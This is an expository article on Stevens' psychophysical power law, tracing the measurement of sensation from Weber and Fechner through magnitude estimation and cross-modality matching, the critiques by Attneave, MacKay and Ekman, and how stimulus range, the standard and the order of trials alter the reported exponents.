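# Stevens' Psychophysical Power Law and Its Dependence on Response Scales

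## Measuring sensation before 1950: Weber, Fechner and the types of scale

Under Stevens' power law, the apparent strength of a stimulus is proportional to its physical strength raised to a fixed power, and each sense has its own power, or exponent. The American psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the law in the 1950s after asking people to assign numbers to the strength of lights, sounds and weights, a method he called magnitude estimation. He took this as evidence that people can measure their sensations on a scale as good as the ones physicists use for length. Critics, notably the British psychologist E. C. Poulton, found that the exponents changed when experimenters changed the range of stimuli, the instructions or the way of answering. The question of whether an observer's numbers can measure a sensation at all is older than Stevens' work.

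Psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli relate to the experiences they produce. It distinguishes stimulus intensity, the strength of a stimulus in physical units, from sensation magnitude, which is how strong the stimulus seems to the observer, the person who receives it. For a sound, a microphone measures the stimulus intensity, and the sensation magnitude is the loudness. Loudness does not increase in proportion to intensity. According to a rule of thumb in HyperPhysics, an online physics reference, the power of a tone must increase about tenfold before it sounds twice as loud. No instrument measures loudness directly, so researchers rely on listeners' responses, such as turning a knob, choosing the louder of two tones or naming a number.

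### Weber's law and Fechner's logarithm

The nineteenth-century approach was to avoid asking people how strong anything seemed, and to ask only whether they could tell two stimuli apart. The German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber reported in 1834 that this depends on the ratio between the stimuli. Take a person lifting small weights. In the figures of Appalachian State University's *Gustav Fechner's Law "S = k Log R"*, a set of teaching notes, the person can just tell 100 grams from 104, but at 1,000 grams needs a comparison weight of 1,040. The smallest detectable change is the just noticeable difference, or jnd, and here it is always 4% of the starting weight. In symbols, with I for stimulus intensity and ΔI for the jnd:

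ΔI = k × I

The constant k, the Weber fraction, differs from sense to sense. Every term in the equation is physical, so it doesn't describe how heavy the weights feel or how big the step from 100 to 104 grams feels.

Weber's law is an approximation. Algom, in *The Weber–Fechner Law* (2021), notes that the Weber fraction often drifts at low intensities, and that for sound the jnd grows as intensity to the power 0.8 or 0.9 instead of 1, a discrepancy researchers call the "near miss". The jnd is also partly a convention. Listeners judge differences near the limit correctly only some of the time, so the experimenter must choose what success rate counts as noticing, and a lower rate gives a smaller k.

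Gustav Fechner, a former student of Weber's, turned this into a measure of sensation in 1860. The textbook version of his argument goes as follows. Start at the threshold I₀, the weakest stimulus the observer can detect. One jnd up is I₀(1 + k), two jnds up is I₀(1 + k)², and after n steps the intensity is

I = I₀ × (1 + k)ⁿ, so n = log(I/I₀) / log(1 + k)

That is only counting. With k at 4%, about 18 steps lead from 100 grams to 200, and another 18 or so from 200 to 400. Now suppose that every jnd feels equally big, adding the same amount c to the sensation S, and that these amounts add up as inches do. Then S = c × n, and

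S = K × log(I/I₀), with K = c / log(1 + k)

Under Fechner's law, equal ratios of stimulus produce equal additions to sensation. Fechner illustrated this in *Elements of Psychophysics* with a table of logarithms, in which going from 10 to 11 adds 0.0414 to the logarithm, as does going from 100 to 110 or from 1,000 to 1,100. The formula also gives zero at the threshold and negative values below it, which Fechner read as unconscious sensations.

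Historians dispute whether Fechner derived his law from just noticeable differences (jnds). Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, find two derivations in his book and maintain that neither uses jnds. On their reading, he assumed that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio, and that felt differences add, so that the difference from a to c is the sum of the differences from a to b and from b to c. Essentially only a logarithm satisfies both conditions. This argument is cleaner, but it still needs a premise about sensation that no experiment on telling weights apart can supply.

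A different premise gives a different law. Suppose each jnd adds a constant fraction e of the sensation already there, as the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman proposed in the 1950s. After n steps the sensation is S₀(1 + e)ⁿ, where S₀ is its value at the threshold, and substituting the same n as before gives

S = S₀ × (I/I₀)^b, with b = log(1 + e) / log(1 + k)

That is a power function, the form of Stevens' law, and it comes from the same data. Weber's law therefore cannot show which of the two is right.

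Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, reports that Fechner's contemporaries saw no independent evidence that jnds are equal, or that anyone can add them together. There is some evidence that they are not equal. According to the Appalachian State notes, people confuse 1,000 and 1,040 grams about as often as 100 and 104, yet the 40-gram difference feels larger than the 4-gram difference. Stevens made a similar argument about sound in 1936. Miller (1975), in *Stanley Smith Stevens*, a memoir by a psychologist who had worked in his laboratory, reports that Stevens drew on experiments in which people judged loudness directly, and showed that loudness grows much faster than the number of jnds. This counts against Fechner only if a listener who sets one tone "twice as loud" as another has identified a real ratio between two sensations.

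### The British committee, 1932 to 1940

Physicists doubted that sensation could be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to consider "quantitative estimates of sensory events". In its interim report of 1938, one member complained that the discussions had changed nobody's mind. The committee asked for more time, but when it issued its final report in 1940, all 19 members held about the same views as when they started. Their test case was Stevens' sone scale of loudness.

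The physicist Norman Campbell was the dominant voice on the committee, and his conditions for measurement explain the deadlock. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* (Reese, 1943) sets them out. The things measured must fall into a consistent order, so that if A exceeds B and B exceeds C, A exceeds C. There must also be a physical way of adding them. To build a scale of weight, an experimenter calls one object 1, finds another that balances it, puts both in one pan, and calls whatever balances the pair 2. The number 2 is then based on a physical operation.

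Mohs' scale of mineral hardness meets the condition of order, at least roughly, but fails the condition of addition. Mohs ranked ten minerals by which could scratch which and numbered them 1 to 10. Scratching does not show how much harder one mineral is than the next. Later tests, such as measuring the work needed to grind a mineral away, showed a larger difference in hardness between 9 and 10 than between 1 and 9.

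No one could name an operation that adds two sensations of loudness the way laying rods end to end adds their lengths. One member argued that any law linking sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone gave "addition" a meaning for sensations. Another, J. Guild, held that calling the psychologists' procedures measurement debased the word. In its final report, the committee allowed that some members, perhaps all, might change their minds given new facts, but added that no experimental method then in general use could establish facts of the right kind. Guild did not dispute the quality of the data, and his objection would have stood even if every listener had agreed exactly.

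### Stevens' four types of scale

Stevens replied by broadening the definition of measurement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) loosened a phrase of Campbell's into "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Different rules give different kinds of scale, and physical addition is one of several ways to construct a scale. He remarked that with three suitable balances one could make a full set of standard weights without ever putting two of them in the same pan.

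Stevens proposed identifying a scale's type by changing all its numbers in a systematic way and checking whether they still represent what was measured. The more drastic the change can be, the less information the numbers carry.

| Type of scale | Changes it survives | A statement that stays true | A statement that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (football shirts) | Any one-for-one swap of numbers | Players 7 and 12 are different people | Player 12 is more than player 7 |
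| Ordinal (Mohs' hardness) | Any change that keeps the order | Diamond is harder than quartz | Two gaps in hardness are equal |
| Interval (Celsius temperature) | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | The step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30° | 20° is twice as hot as 10° |
| Ratio (length, weight) | Multiplying by a positive constant only | This rod is twice as long as that one | The length is "2", with no unit given |

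Temperature and length show the difference between the last two rows. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The steps are still equal, at 18 degrees each, but 68 is not twice 50. A two-metre rod, however, is still twice as long as a one-metre rod when both are measured in feet. This is why a ratio scale needs a true zero.

The type of scale also limits which calculations are meaningful. Suppose two observers rate two sounds from 1 to 7, giving sound X a 2 and a 6 and sound Y two 5s. Y has the higher average, 5 against 4. But if the ratings only show order, category 6 could be renamed 9 and category 7 renamed 10, and X would then have the higher average, 5.5 against 5. Stevens said that, strictly speaking, ordinal data should not be averaged, but he conceded that psychologists did so all the time, often with good results. Statisticians have never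 agreed on how binding such rules are. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Velleman and Wilkinson objected to software that enforces the scheme while ignoring its early critics.

Stevens classed his sone scale as a ratio scale because listeners had judged the loudness ratios of pairs of tones and he had assigned the numbers to match. This reasoning is the weak point in his reply to the committee. McGrane (2015), in *Stevens' forgotten crossroads*, observes that the type of scale now depends on which operations the researcher chooses, so a researcher who asks for ratios gets a ratio scale. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, separates the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the practical task of assigning numbers to it, and argues that psychologists' definition of measurement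 draws attention away from the scientific task.

Stevens' own test can illustrate the worry. Squaring the sone values 1, 2 and 4 gives 1, 4 and 16, which preserves the order of the tones and keeps equal ratios equal. It breaks only the link between the listener's word "twice" and the number 2. The size of an exponent depends entirely on that link, because squaring the numbers doubles the exponent.

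### Reading a plot with two logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the gap from 1 to 10 is as wide as the gap from 10 to 100. Psychophysicists plot sensation against stimulus with both axes logarithmic because of what this does to a power function. Taking logarithms of S = a × I^b gives

log S = log a + b × log I

which is a straight line with slope b. The constant a slides the line up or down and depends on the choice of units, so researchers compare the exponents.

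Take a tone that doubles in loudness each time its energy goes up tenfold:

| Sound energy | Loudness | Log of energy | Log of loudness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 3 | 0.90 |

On ordinary axes these points make a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. In the logarithmic columns, sensation increases by 0.30 for each increase of 1 in the stimulus, so the exponent is 0.30. A slope below 1 means that sensation grows proportionally more slowly than the stimulus, and a slope above 1 means that it grows faster. With the typical exponents listed in Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents*, doubling the light from a target in the dark multiplies its brightness by 1.26 (exponent 0.33), while doubling the coarseness of emery cloth multiplies its felt roughness by 2.83 (exponent 1.5). Fechner's law gives a curve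 that flattens when both axes are logarithmic, and a straight line when only the stimulus axis is.

Stevens pointed out that only values on a ratio scale may properly be converted to logarithms. An interval scale would permit adding 3 to every loudness in the table, which gives 4, 5, 7 and 11. The slopes between neighbouring points then become 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, so the points no longer fall on a straight line and there is no single exponent to report. A straight line on these axes is therefore evidence for a power law of sensation only if the observer's numbers have a true zero.

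### Decibels, and why loudness has two exponents

Acousticians can state the physical strength of a sound as a pressure or as an energy (strictly, the power passing through a unit of area). Energy is proportional to the square of pressure. The decibel covers both. As the textbook chapter *The Mechanics of Hearing* gives the formula, the level of a sound in decibels is

10 × log(E/E₀) = 20 × log(P/P₀)

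with logarithms to base 10, E for energy, P for pressure, and a reference pressure P₀ of 20 micropascals. The 20 is there because squaring a number doubles its logarithm. A rise of 20 decibels is thus a hundredfold rise in energy and a tenfold rise in pressure. A rise of 10 decibels is tenfold in energy and about 3.16-fold in pressure.

Stevens (1955) reviewed the published and unpublished evidence on loudness and concluded that, for the typical listener, the loudness of a 1,000-cycle tone grows as its energy to the power 0.3. He defined 1 sone as the loudness of this tone at 40 decibels. Each additional 10 decibels multiplies the energy by 10 and the loudness by about 2 (10^0.3 ≈ 2), so the loudness is about 2 sones at 50 decibels and 4 at 60. The same 10 decibels multiplies the pressure by only 3.16, because energy is proportional to the square of pressure. The exponent is therefore 0.6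 when the stimulus is measured as pressure: (P²)^0.3 = P^0.6.

Confusing exponents for sound pressure with exponents for sound energy can hide a real disagreement. Marks (1974), in *On scales of sensation*, collected loudness exponents from dozens of experiments and stated them all in terms of sound pressure. The median was 0.54 where observers judged ratios and 0.27 where they judged intervals, for instance by rating sounds from 1 to 7. The interval median is close to Stevens' 0.3 only because his exponent refers to energy. Converted to energy, the interval median is about 0.14, less than half his value.

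## Magnitude estimation and the power law, 1953 to 1966

Most of the judgments behind the early sone scale came from listeners who adjusted one tone until it sounded half or twice as loud as another. In 1953 Stevens began asking people to assign numbers to loudness directly. He had directed Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory during the war, and according to Miller's memoir he lost interest in government science boards after 1952 and returned to his own research. By his own account, the new method came out of a friendly argument in which a colleague complained that Stevens seemed to think every loudness had a number, so anyone who heard a tone should be able to give its number. Stevens thought this was worth trying.

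Researchers had asked people to judge ratios between sensations before Stevens did. Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) trace the practice to Merkel in 1888 and to Richardson and Ross in 1930. They also distinguish two ways of building a scale of sensation. Some researchers collect simple judgments, test whether these fit together as a numerical scale requires, and only then calculate scale values. Stevens took the numbers directly from his observers and concentrated on finding biases that might distort them.

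### The procedure

A magnitude estimation experiment on loudness uses tones that differ only in level, such as eight tones of 1,000 cycles per second from 30 to 100 decibels in steps of 10. In one version, the experimenter plays a reference tone, called the standard, and gives it a number, called the modulus, which is often 10. In his 1956 loudness experiments, Stevens told listeners to call a tone 70 if it sounded seven times as loud as the standard, and 2 if it sounded a fifth as loud. They could use whole numbers, fractions or decimals. He also told them not to worry about being consistent with their earlier answers.

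*Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958) describes the other version, which has no standard. The observer hears the tones in irregular order and gives them numbers proportional to their apparent magnitude, starting from whatever number seems right. The irregular order matters because an observer who heard the tones get steadily louder could just count upwards. Stevens also wanted as few rules as possible about which numbers to use, because he thought that constraints on the observer often caused bias.

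The experimenter then has to combine answers from many people, some of whom use far larger numbers than others. Suppose each step in a series of tones multiplies the sound pressure by ten. One observer answers 1, 2, 4 and another answers 50, 150, 450. The ordinary averages are 25.5, 76 and 227, which roughly triple at each step, so the first observer has almost no influence. Averaging the logarithms and converting back (the geometric mean) gives about 7.1, 17.3 and 42.4. These grow by a factor of 2.45 at each step, between the observers' own factors of 2 and 3, and the exponent of the averaged data is the average of the two individual exponents. Stevens generally advised using medians, because an occasional observer may stray without limit, and he noted that the geometric mean often falls close to the median. Either kind of average can also produce a straighter line than the individual observers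 do.

The last step is to plot the averages against stimulus intensity on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. If the median answer is 2.5 at 60 decibels and 40 at 100 decibels, the median grows 16-fold while the sound pressure grows 100-fold, so the slope is log 16 / log 100, or 0.60.

### Exponents for loudness and the other senses

In 1956, Stevens found that the loudness of tones heard through both ears grew as about the 0.3 power of sound intensity. This exponent agreed with the value in his 1955 review. An observer whose answers followed this law exactly from 30 to 100 decibels would give the loudest tone a number about 126 times as large as the number for the quietest.

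Stevens and his colleagues at Harvard then repeated the exercise with lights, weights, lines, smells, vibrations and electric shocks. By early 1958 Stevens could report that the power law seemed to hold for at least 16 kinds of sensation. Poulton's *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents* (1967) lists 21 of the exponents along with the stimuli that had produced them. The table includes six of these, and its last column shows what each exponent implies.

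| Sensation | Stimuli used | Exponent | Doubling the stimulus multiplies the sensation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (a patch of light 5 degrees wide) | 44 to 104 decibels | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Loudness (both ears, sound pressure) | 30 to 100 decibels | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Length of a line | 4 to 111 centimetres | 1.0 | 2 |
| Heaviness | 19 to 193 grams | 1.45 | 2.7 |
| Force of handgrip | 4 to 40 pounds | 1.70 | 3.2 |
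| Electric shock | 0.38 to 1.15 milliamperes | 3.5 | 11 |

Even at Harvard, exponents depended on the conditions of measurement. The brightness exponent was 0.50 instead of 0.33 for a point of light, and the loudness exponent was 0.54 instead of 0.60 for a tone heard in one ear. *Stevens' Power Law*, a set of teaching notes from the Rochester Institute of Technology, gives the loudness exponent as 0.67. The stimulus ranges also differed, from a factor of 3 for electric current to a factor of 10 million for sound energy. Narrow ranges tended to go with large exponents, and the later dispute over the range effect centered on this tendency.

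Stevens expected the law to cover only some kinds of perception. He distinguished prothetic sensations, which concern how much, such as loudness, brightness and heaviness, from metathetic sensations, which concern what or where, such as pitch and position. He guessed that a stronger prothetic stimulus adds excitation to what is already present in the nervous system, whereas a change of pitch substitutes one excitation for another. Power functions appeared throughout the prothetic group, but pitch, as measured by listeners' direct judgments, was not a power function of frequency.

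### From a straight line to a ratio scale

Stevens' claim that these numbers form a ratio scale of sensation rests on four steps:

1. The experimenter instructs observers to give numbers in proportion to how strong each stimulus seems.
2. Equal ratios between stimuli turn out to give equal ratios between the typical numbers.
3. Observers do what the instruction asks, so the ratio between two numbers is the ratio between two sensations.
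4. Equal stimulus ratios therefore produce equal sensation ratios, sensation magnitude is a power function of stimulus intensity, and only the unit of the scale is arbitrary.

The mathematics in the fourth step is sound. If multiplying the intensity by c multiplies the sensation by a factor h(c), whatever the starting intensity, then multiplying the intensity by c and then by d multiplies the sensation by h(c) × h(d). This is the same as multiplying the intensity by cd, so h(cd) = h(c) × h(d). The only smooth functions with this property are powers, so h(c) = c^b for some exponent b.

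The argument depends most on its third step, which the experiment does not test. The tone produces a sensation, S = f(I), and the observer turns that sensation into a number, N = g(S). The experimenter sees only I and N. A straight line with slope 0.60 shows that the two functions together amount to a power function with that exponent, but not how much of the 0.60 comes from hearing and how much from the way the observer uses numbers. If g is simple proportion, as the instruction requires, the whole exponent comes from hearing. But the evidence that g is proportion is that the observer was instructed to assign numbers in proportion to sensation.

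In 1958 Stevens described a task that uses no numbers. The experimenter shows two lights, and the observer adjusts two sounds until the ratio of their loudnesses seems equal to the ratio of the lights' brightnesses. If the physical ratio of the sounds always equals that of the lights raised to a constant power, and the observer really is equating ratios, then both sensations are power functions of their stimuli. Joseph C. Stevens, a colleague at Harvard, had tried this and found that observers set the sounds to about the same physical ratio as the lights. This is consistent with exponents of about 0.3 for both brightness and loudness, when the physical quantities are light and sound energy.

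Stevens himself noted that this method can show how two exponents are related, for instance that they are equal, but cannot give the value of either. He called the resulting scale a logarithmic interval scale, on which every value x can be replaced by a × x^b without losing any information. He also mentioned experiments in which W. R. Garner had asked listeners to equate loudness ratios. The listeners seemed unable to separate this task from equating loudness differences, which is a difficulty for a method that depends on people recognizing ratios by ear.

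### Matching one sense to another

The evidence that impressed people most came from a simpler task, cross-modality matching, in which the observer adjusts one kind of sensation until it seems as strong as another. In the handgrip version, the observer squeezes a dynamometer, which measures force, until the effort feels as strong as a tone sounds.

The two exponents predict what should happen. Suppose that loudness grows as P^0.60, where P is the sound pressure, and the sensation of gripping grows as F^1.70, where F is the force. When the observer has made the two sensations equal,

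F^1.70 = constant × P^0.60, so F = constant × P^(0.60/1.70) = constant × P^0.35

On logarithmic axes, the matching forces should fall on a straight line with a slope of 0.35, so a tenfold rise in sound pressure should make people squeeze about 2.25 times as hard.

Stevens, Mack and Stevens (1960), in *Growth of sensation on seven continua as measured by force of handgrip*, had students and professional staff match their grip to electric current, light, noise, a tone and vibration. The measured slopes were close to the predicted ones.

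| Stimulus | Exponent from magnitude estimation | Predicted handgrip slope | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric current | 3.5 | 2.06 | 2.13 |
| Vibration | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1,000-cycle tone | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| White noise (a steady hiss) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Light | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The worst prediction, for white noise, is off by about a sixth. The others are within about a tenth, although the slopes cover a tenfold range. Grip matched to lifted weights gave a slope of 0.79 against a prediction of 0.85. The predictions could have failed, because Stevens had obtained the exponents from numbers people called out, and the squeezing task used no numbers. If observers had been inventing their answers, or using numbers differently for shocks than for lights, there would have been no reason to expect the slopes to match the predictions.

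In these studies the observer always controlled the grip. Later work shows that the slope changes when the observer adjusts the other stimulus instead, because people tend to compress the range of whatever they are adjusting. The gap between the two slopes can be small or large, depending on how noisy the matches are. A single measured slope is therefore one of two possible values, and agreement to the second decimal place is partly luck. *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness* reports that relatively few experiments have directly tested whether the matching exponent equals the ratio of the other two exponents. Those that did found that it does, for example with loudness and line length, and with pain and handgrip.

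It is also unclear how people match a squeeze to a sound. The review *Sensory translation between audition and vision* quotes the psychologists Mellers and Birnbaum on the competing accounts. In the mapping theory, sensations of every kind share a common scale of strength, and the observer finds the squeeze that is as strong as the sound. In the relation theory, a squeeze and a sound cannot be compared directly, any more than grams can be compared with centimetres, so the observer compares the ratio of this sound to the last with the ratio of this squeeze to the last. In Mellers and Birnbaum's own experiments, observers instead seemed to match positions, pairing a stimulus in the middle of one set with one in the middle of the other. If people match this way, the slope depends on which stimuli the experimenter has put in each set, as well as on the senses involved.

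### Numbers as one more kind of stimulus

Between 1962 and 1964 several critics accepted Stevens' data, including the handgrip slopes, but disputed what he had inferred from them. The American psychologist Fred Attneave argued in 1962 that people also judge the size of numbers, so 100 may not seem ten times as large as 10. Poulton reports that Attneave proposed a power function for the perceived size of numbers, with an exponent of about 0.4, which would make 100 seem only about 2.5 times as large as 10.

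On this view, an observer making a magnitude estimate searches for a number that seems as large as the tone seems loud. If the apparent size of a number N grows as N^0.4, and the observer's numbers grow as P^0.60, then loudness itself grows as (P^0.60)^0.4, or P^0.24. The same correction multiplies every exponent in the table by 0.4, which lowers brightness from 0.33 to 0.13, length from 1.0 to 0.40, heaviness from 1.45 to 0.58, shock from 3.5 to 1.4, and handgrip from 1.70 to 0.68.

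The predicted slope for matching grip to loudness is now 0.24/0.68, which is still 0.35 because the common factor of 0.4 cancels. Any other common factor would cancel too, so every entry in the handgrip table would be the same even if all the exponents were two and a half times too large or half their true size.

The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay went further in 1963, and showed that the sensations need not follow a power law at all. He suggested that the brain registers the intensity of a stimulus by generating an internal activity to match the incoming signal. Suppose that this activity grows with the logarithm of the intensity, as in Fechner's law, and that the activity representing a number grows with the logarithm of the number:

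activity for the stimulus = k × log I

activity for the number = m × log N

The observer picks the number that makes the two activities equal. Then m × log N = k × log I, so log N = (k/m) × log I, and

N = I^(k/m)

This is Stevens' power law, derived for an observer whose responses are all logarithmic. Adding a constant to either activity changes only the unit. In this model, the exponent compares the steepness of two logarithmic curves, one for the sense and one for numbers, rather than measuring how fast a sensation grows.

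An example with made-up figures shows that this account also covers the handgrip results. Suppose a tenfold rise in sound pressure adds 6 units of activity, a tenfold rise in grip force adds 17, and a tenfold rise in a number adds 10. When the pressure rises tenfold, the observer needs a number with 6 more units of activity, so the number is multiplied by 10^(6/10) and the exponent for loudness is 0.60. The same calculation gives handgrip an exponent of 17/10, or 1.70. To match the sound with a squeeze, the observer needs 6 more units from the hand, so the force rises by a factor of 10^(6/17), and the slope is 0.35.

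| Assumed apparent size of a number N | Loudness then grows as | Sensation of grip then grows as | Exponents from magnitude estimation | Handgrip slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (Stevens) | P^0.60 | F^1.70 | 0.60 and 1.70 | 0.35 |
| N^0.4 (Attneave) | P^0.24 | F^0.68 | 0.60 and 1.70 | 0.35 |
| log N (MacKay) | 0.60 × log P | 1.70 × log F | 0.60 and 1.70 | 0.35 |

Ekman, who had earlier obtained a power law from just noticeable differences, published the same logarithmic derivation in 1964 and presented it as a reason to regard the power law as a special case of Fechner's law. In the same year Michel Treisman concluded more generally that magnitude estimation is itself a kind of cross-modality matching, with numbers as one of the two continua. Such an experiment shows which values on two continua match. It can't show the shape of either continuum separately, so it gives no reason to prefer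 a power law of sensation to a logarithmic one.

The handgrip prediction, calculated from the exponents 0.60 and 1.70, assumes only that a tone and a squeeze feel equally strong if people call both "20". This requires observers to turn sensations into numbers in the same way for sounds and squeezes, whether that way is proportional, compressed or logarithmic. The success of the matching experiments is good evidence that observers do this, which could not be taken for granted, but it is no evidence that their numbers are proportional to sensation.

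Attneave's and MacKay's proposals belong to one continuous family. If the exponent 0.4 is replaced by a smaller exponent m, the apparent size of a number N can be rescaled as (N^m − 1)/m, which changes only the zero point and the unit. This expression approaches the natural logarithm of N as m shrinks towards zero. Stevens' position corresponds to m = 1 and Fechner's to m = 0, and the results of magnitude estimation and cross-modality matching fit every member of the family equally well.

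### Judging intervals, and Stevens' replies

Asking an observer to find the tone whose loudness lies halfway between two others does distinguish the members of this family. Suppose the two tones are called 1 and 9. If the numbers are proportional to loudness, the observer should choose the tone called 5. With Attneave's exponent of 0.4, the observer should choose the tone called 3.8, and on the logarithmic account, the tone called 3.

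Stevens had already reported in 1958 that on prothetic continua, which concern how much, observers systematically set the midpoint lower than magnitude estimation predicts. Observers also sorted stimuli on nine such continua into equally spaced categories, and their ratings flattened out when he plotted them against magnitude estimates. Both results lie in the direction that Attneave's and MacKay's accounts require.

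He drew the opposite conclusion, that people generally cannot bisect an interval of this kind without a systematic error, and that the only proper way to find equal intervals is to construct a ratio scale first. Taken alone, this argument is circular, since he measured the error against the scale in question. But he had reason to expect such an error, because people tell weak stimuli apart more easily than strong ones. On his scale, a listener confuses tones of 100 and 101 sones more often than tones of 1.0 and 1.5 sones, although the first gap is twice as wide. An observer who judges distance by ease of discrimination will overrate the gaps at the weak end and put the midpoint too low.

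A follower of Fechner can use the same example. On a logarithmic scale the step from 100 to 101 is much smaller than the step from 1.0 to 1.5, so the confusions are what one would expect. The disagreement is about which answers to believe when a person's judgments of ratios conflict with their judgments of differences, and Stevens believed the ratios. On pitch and position, where discrimination is about equally good all along the scale, he found that bisection and magnitude estimation tended to agree. That fits his explanation that uneven discrimination causes the conflict, and is harder to reconcile with a compressed sense of number that applies to every judgment alike. It is probably the best evidence in his paper against the critics. It isn't decisive, because he allowed that magnitude estimates on these continua may or may not follow a power function, and he attributed some of the irregularities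 in their category scales to landmarks and familiarity.

Another defence was to combine methods so that their errors would cancel. In magnitude production, the reverse of magnitude estimation, the experimenter names a number and the observer adjusts the stimulus to match it. Stevens compared using both to weighing an object twice, swapping the pans to correct for a lopsided balance. This cancels errors that change direction when the task does, such as observers' tendency to compress the range of whatever they are adjusting. It does not remove errors in how observers perceive the numbers. If 100 seems only 2.5 times as large as 10, it does so whether the observer says the number or hears it, so both tasks give the same wrong exponent.

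The exponent for length, where the numbers look most trustworthy, gives Stevens' defenders a better argument. People judging the lengths of lines give numbers proportional to the real lengths. With Attneave's correction, a two-metre line would look only about 1.3 times as long as a one-metre line. Hardly anyone would accept that, so perhaps people do use numbers proportionally. But people grow up with rulers and have more practice judging physical length than the other quantities, so an observer who answers "twice" may be estimating centimetres instead of reporting how the line looks. Stevens knew this problem by its old name, the "stimulus error". Judging the physical object is the right approach in wool grading, but psychologists studying sensation try to avoid it.

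In the early 1960s Stevens also argued that a power law would be useful to an animal. When daylight fades, the light reaching the eye from every part of a scene falls by the same factor. Under a power law the ratios between apparent brightnesses stay the same, so a photograph looks much the same in sun and shade. But under a logarithmic law the differences between apparent brightnesses stay the same, which would serve the animal just as well. In 1970 he collected recordings from sense organs and nerves whose responses grew as power functions of the stimulus. This evidence is more direct because it doesn't depend on anyone's use of numbers, but applying it to sensation requires assuming that sensation is proportional to neural response.

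That left Stevens with his 1946 definition of measurement, under which a researcher who asks for ratios gets a ratio scale. On this definition, the numbers do not represent an underlying quantity that they could distort. The exponent then describes how people respond to a particular instruction. It can count as a property of hearing or sight only if it stays much the same when the experimenter changes the details of the task.

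## How range, standard and response method changed the exponent, from 1955

The sound-pressure exponents for loudness that Marks collected in 1974 from experiments using ratio judgments varied by a factor of about two. A rise of 40 decibels multiplies the pressure by 100, which makes a sound about 6 times as loud if the exponent is 0.4 and about 40 times as loud if it is 0.8.

Differences between listeners account for part of the spread, because individual exponents can vary as much as the published averages do. Marks also attributed some of it to the stimulus range and the procedure. From 1955, researchers tried to separate these influences by changing one part of the experiment at a time while testing the same sense.

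### Stimulus range and the standard

Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, credit the psychologist Trygg Engen with first reporting, in 1956, that a wider stimulus range gives a smaller exponent. Marks cites Stevens' 1956 loudness paper and Jones and Woskow's 1966 work for the same finding. Poulton later found the same relation when he compared different senses.

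A listener whose numbers grow 16-fold over 40 decibels has an exponent of 0.60. If the experimenter widens the range to 60 decibels, the numbers must grow 63-fold to keep the same exponent. If they grow only 32-fold, the exponent falls to 0.50, even though the listener's hearing has not changed.

Some exponents changed little when the range did. *A power law for perceived contrast in human vision* reported in 1981 that the exponent for perceived contrast, or how strongly patterns of light and dark seem to stand out, stayed near 0.7 when the range of contrasts grew from tenfold to a hundredfold. Babkoff, in *Magnitude estimation of short electrocutaneous pulses*, compared two experiments on brief electric shocks that differed in the number and range of shocks and in the position of the standard. Only the constant in front of the power function changed. So the range effect is common, but its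 size in any one experiment is hard to predict.

Engen and Levy reported in 1955 that the exponents for brightness and weight were larger when the standard lay in the middle of the stimulus range than when it lay near one end. For the apparent size of circles, however, having a standard at all raised the exponent, and its position in the range made little difference.

Fagot and Pokorny (1989), in *Bias effects on magnitude and ratio estimation power function exponents*, proposed how a standard distorts people's answers. Twelve people judged the loudness of tones and the heaviness of weights from 75 to 500 grams, first without a standard and then against a standard assigned the value 100. The heaviness exponent was 1.02 without the standard and 1.35 with it, rising for 10 of the 12 people. The loudness exponent hardly changed (0.42 without the standard and 0.41 with it). Because everyone did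 the tasks in the same order, practice may explain some of the change in the heaviness exponent.

In their model, the observer's answer is the true ratio multiplied by a constant error, which can differ for stimuli above and below the standard. If the standard is called 100 and a person's numbers for lighter weights are always a fifth too low, weights that feel half and a quarter as heavy get 40 and 20 instead of 50 and 25. The ratio between the two answers is still 2, so the error does not affect an exponent calculated only from stimuli on the same side of the standard. When Fagot and Pokorny allowed for the errors in this way, the effect of the standard nearly disappeared.

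The model could also explain Engen and Levy's result. If answers are too low for stimuli below the standard and too high for stimuli above it, the answers jump at the standard, and a single line fitted across the jump is too steep. When the standard is at the end of the range, all the other stimuli are on one side of it, so the line doesn't cross a jump.

### The order of trials

Even when the stimuli come in an irregular order, each one affects the judgment of the next. In 1973 David Cross found that listeners gave a noise a higher number when the noise before it had been louder. DeCarlo and Cross (1990), in *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling*, set out what this does to the exponent. If I is the present stimulus, J the one before it and N the observer's number, Cross's equation is

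log N = constant + (b − c) × log I + c × log J

Here b is the exponent without any influence from the previous trial, and c is the strength of that influence. In an irregular series, the previous stimulus is, on average, near the middle of the range. Weak stimuli therefore usually follow stronger ones, which pull the answer up, and strong stimuli usually follow weaker ones, which pull it down. An experimenter who ignores the previous stimulus and fits the usual line gets a slope of b − c. Cross estimated c at 0.055 for loudness, and the same equation gave about 0.10 and 0.18 for two other sets of data. If b is 0.60, the published exponent could be from 0.42 to 0.55, depending on c.

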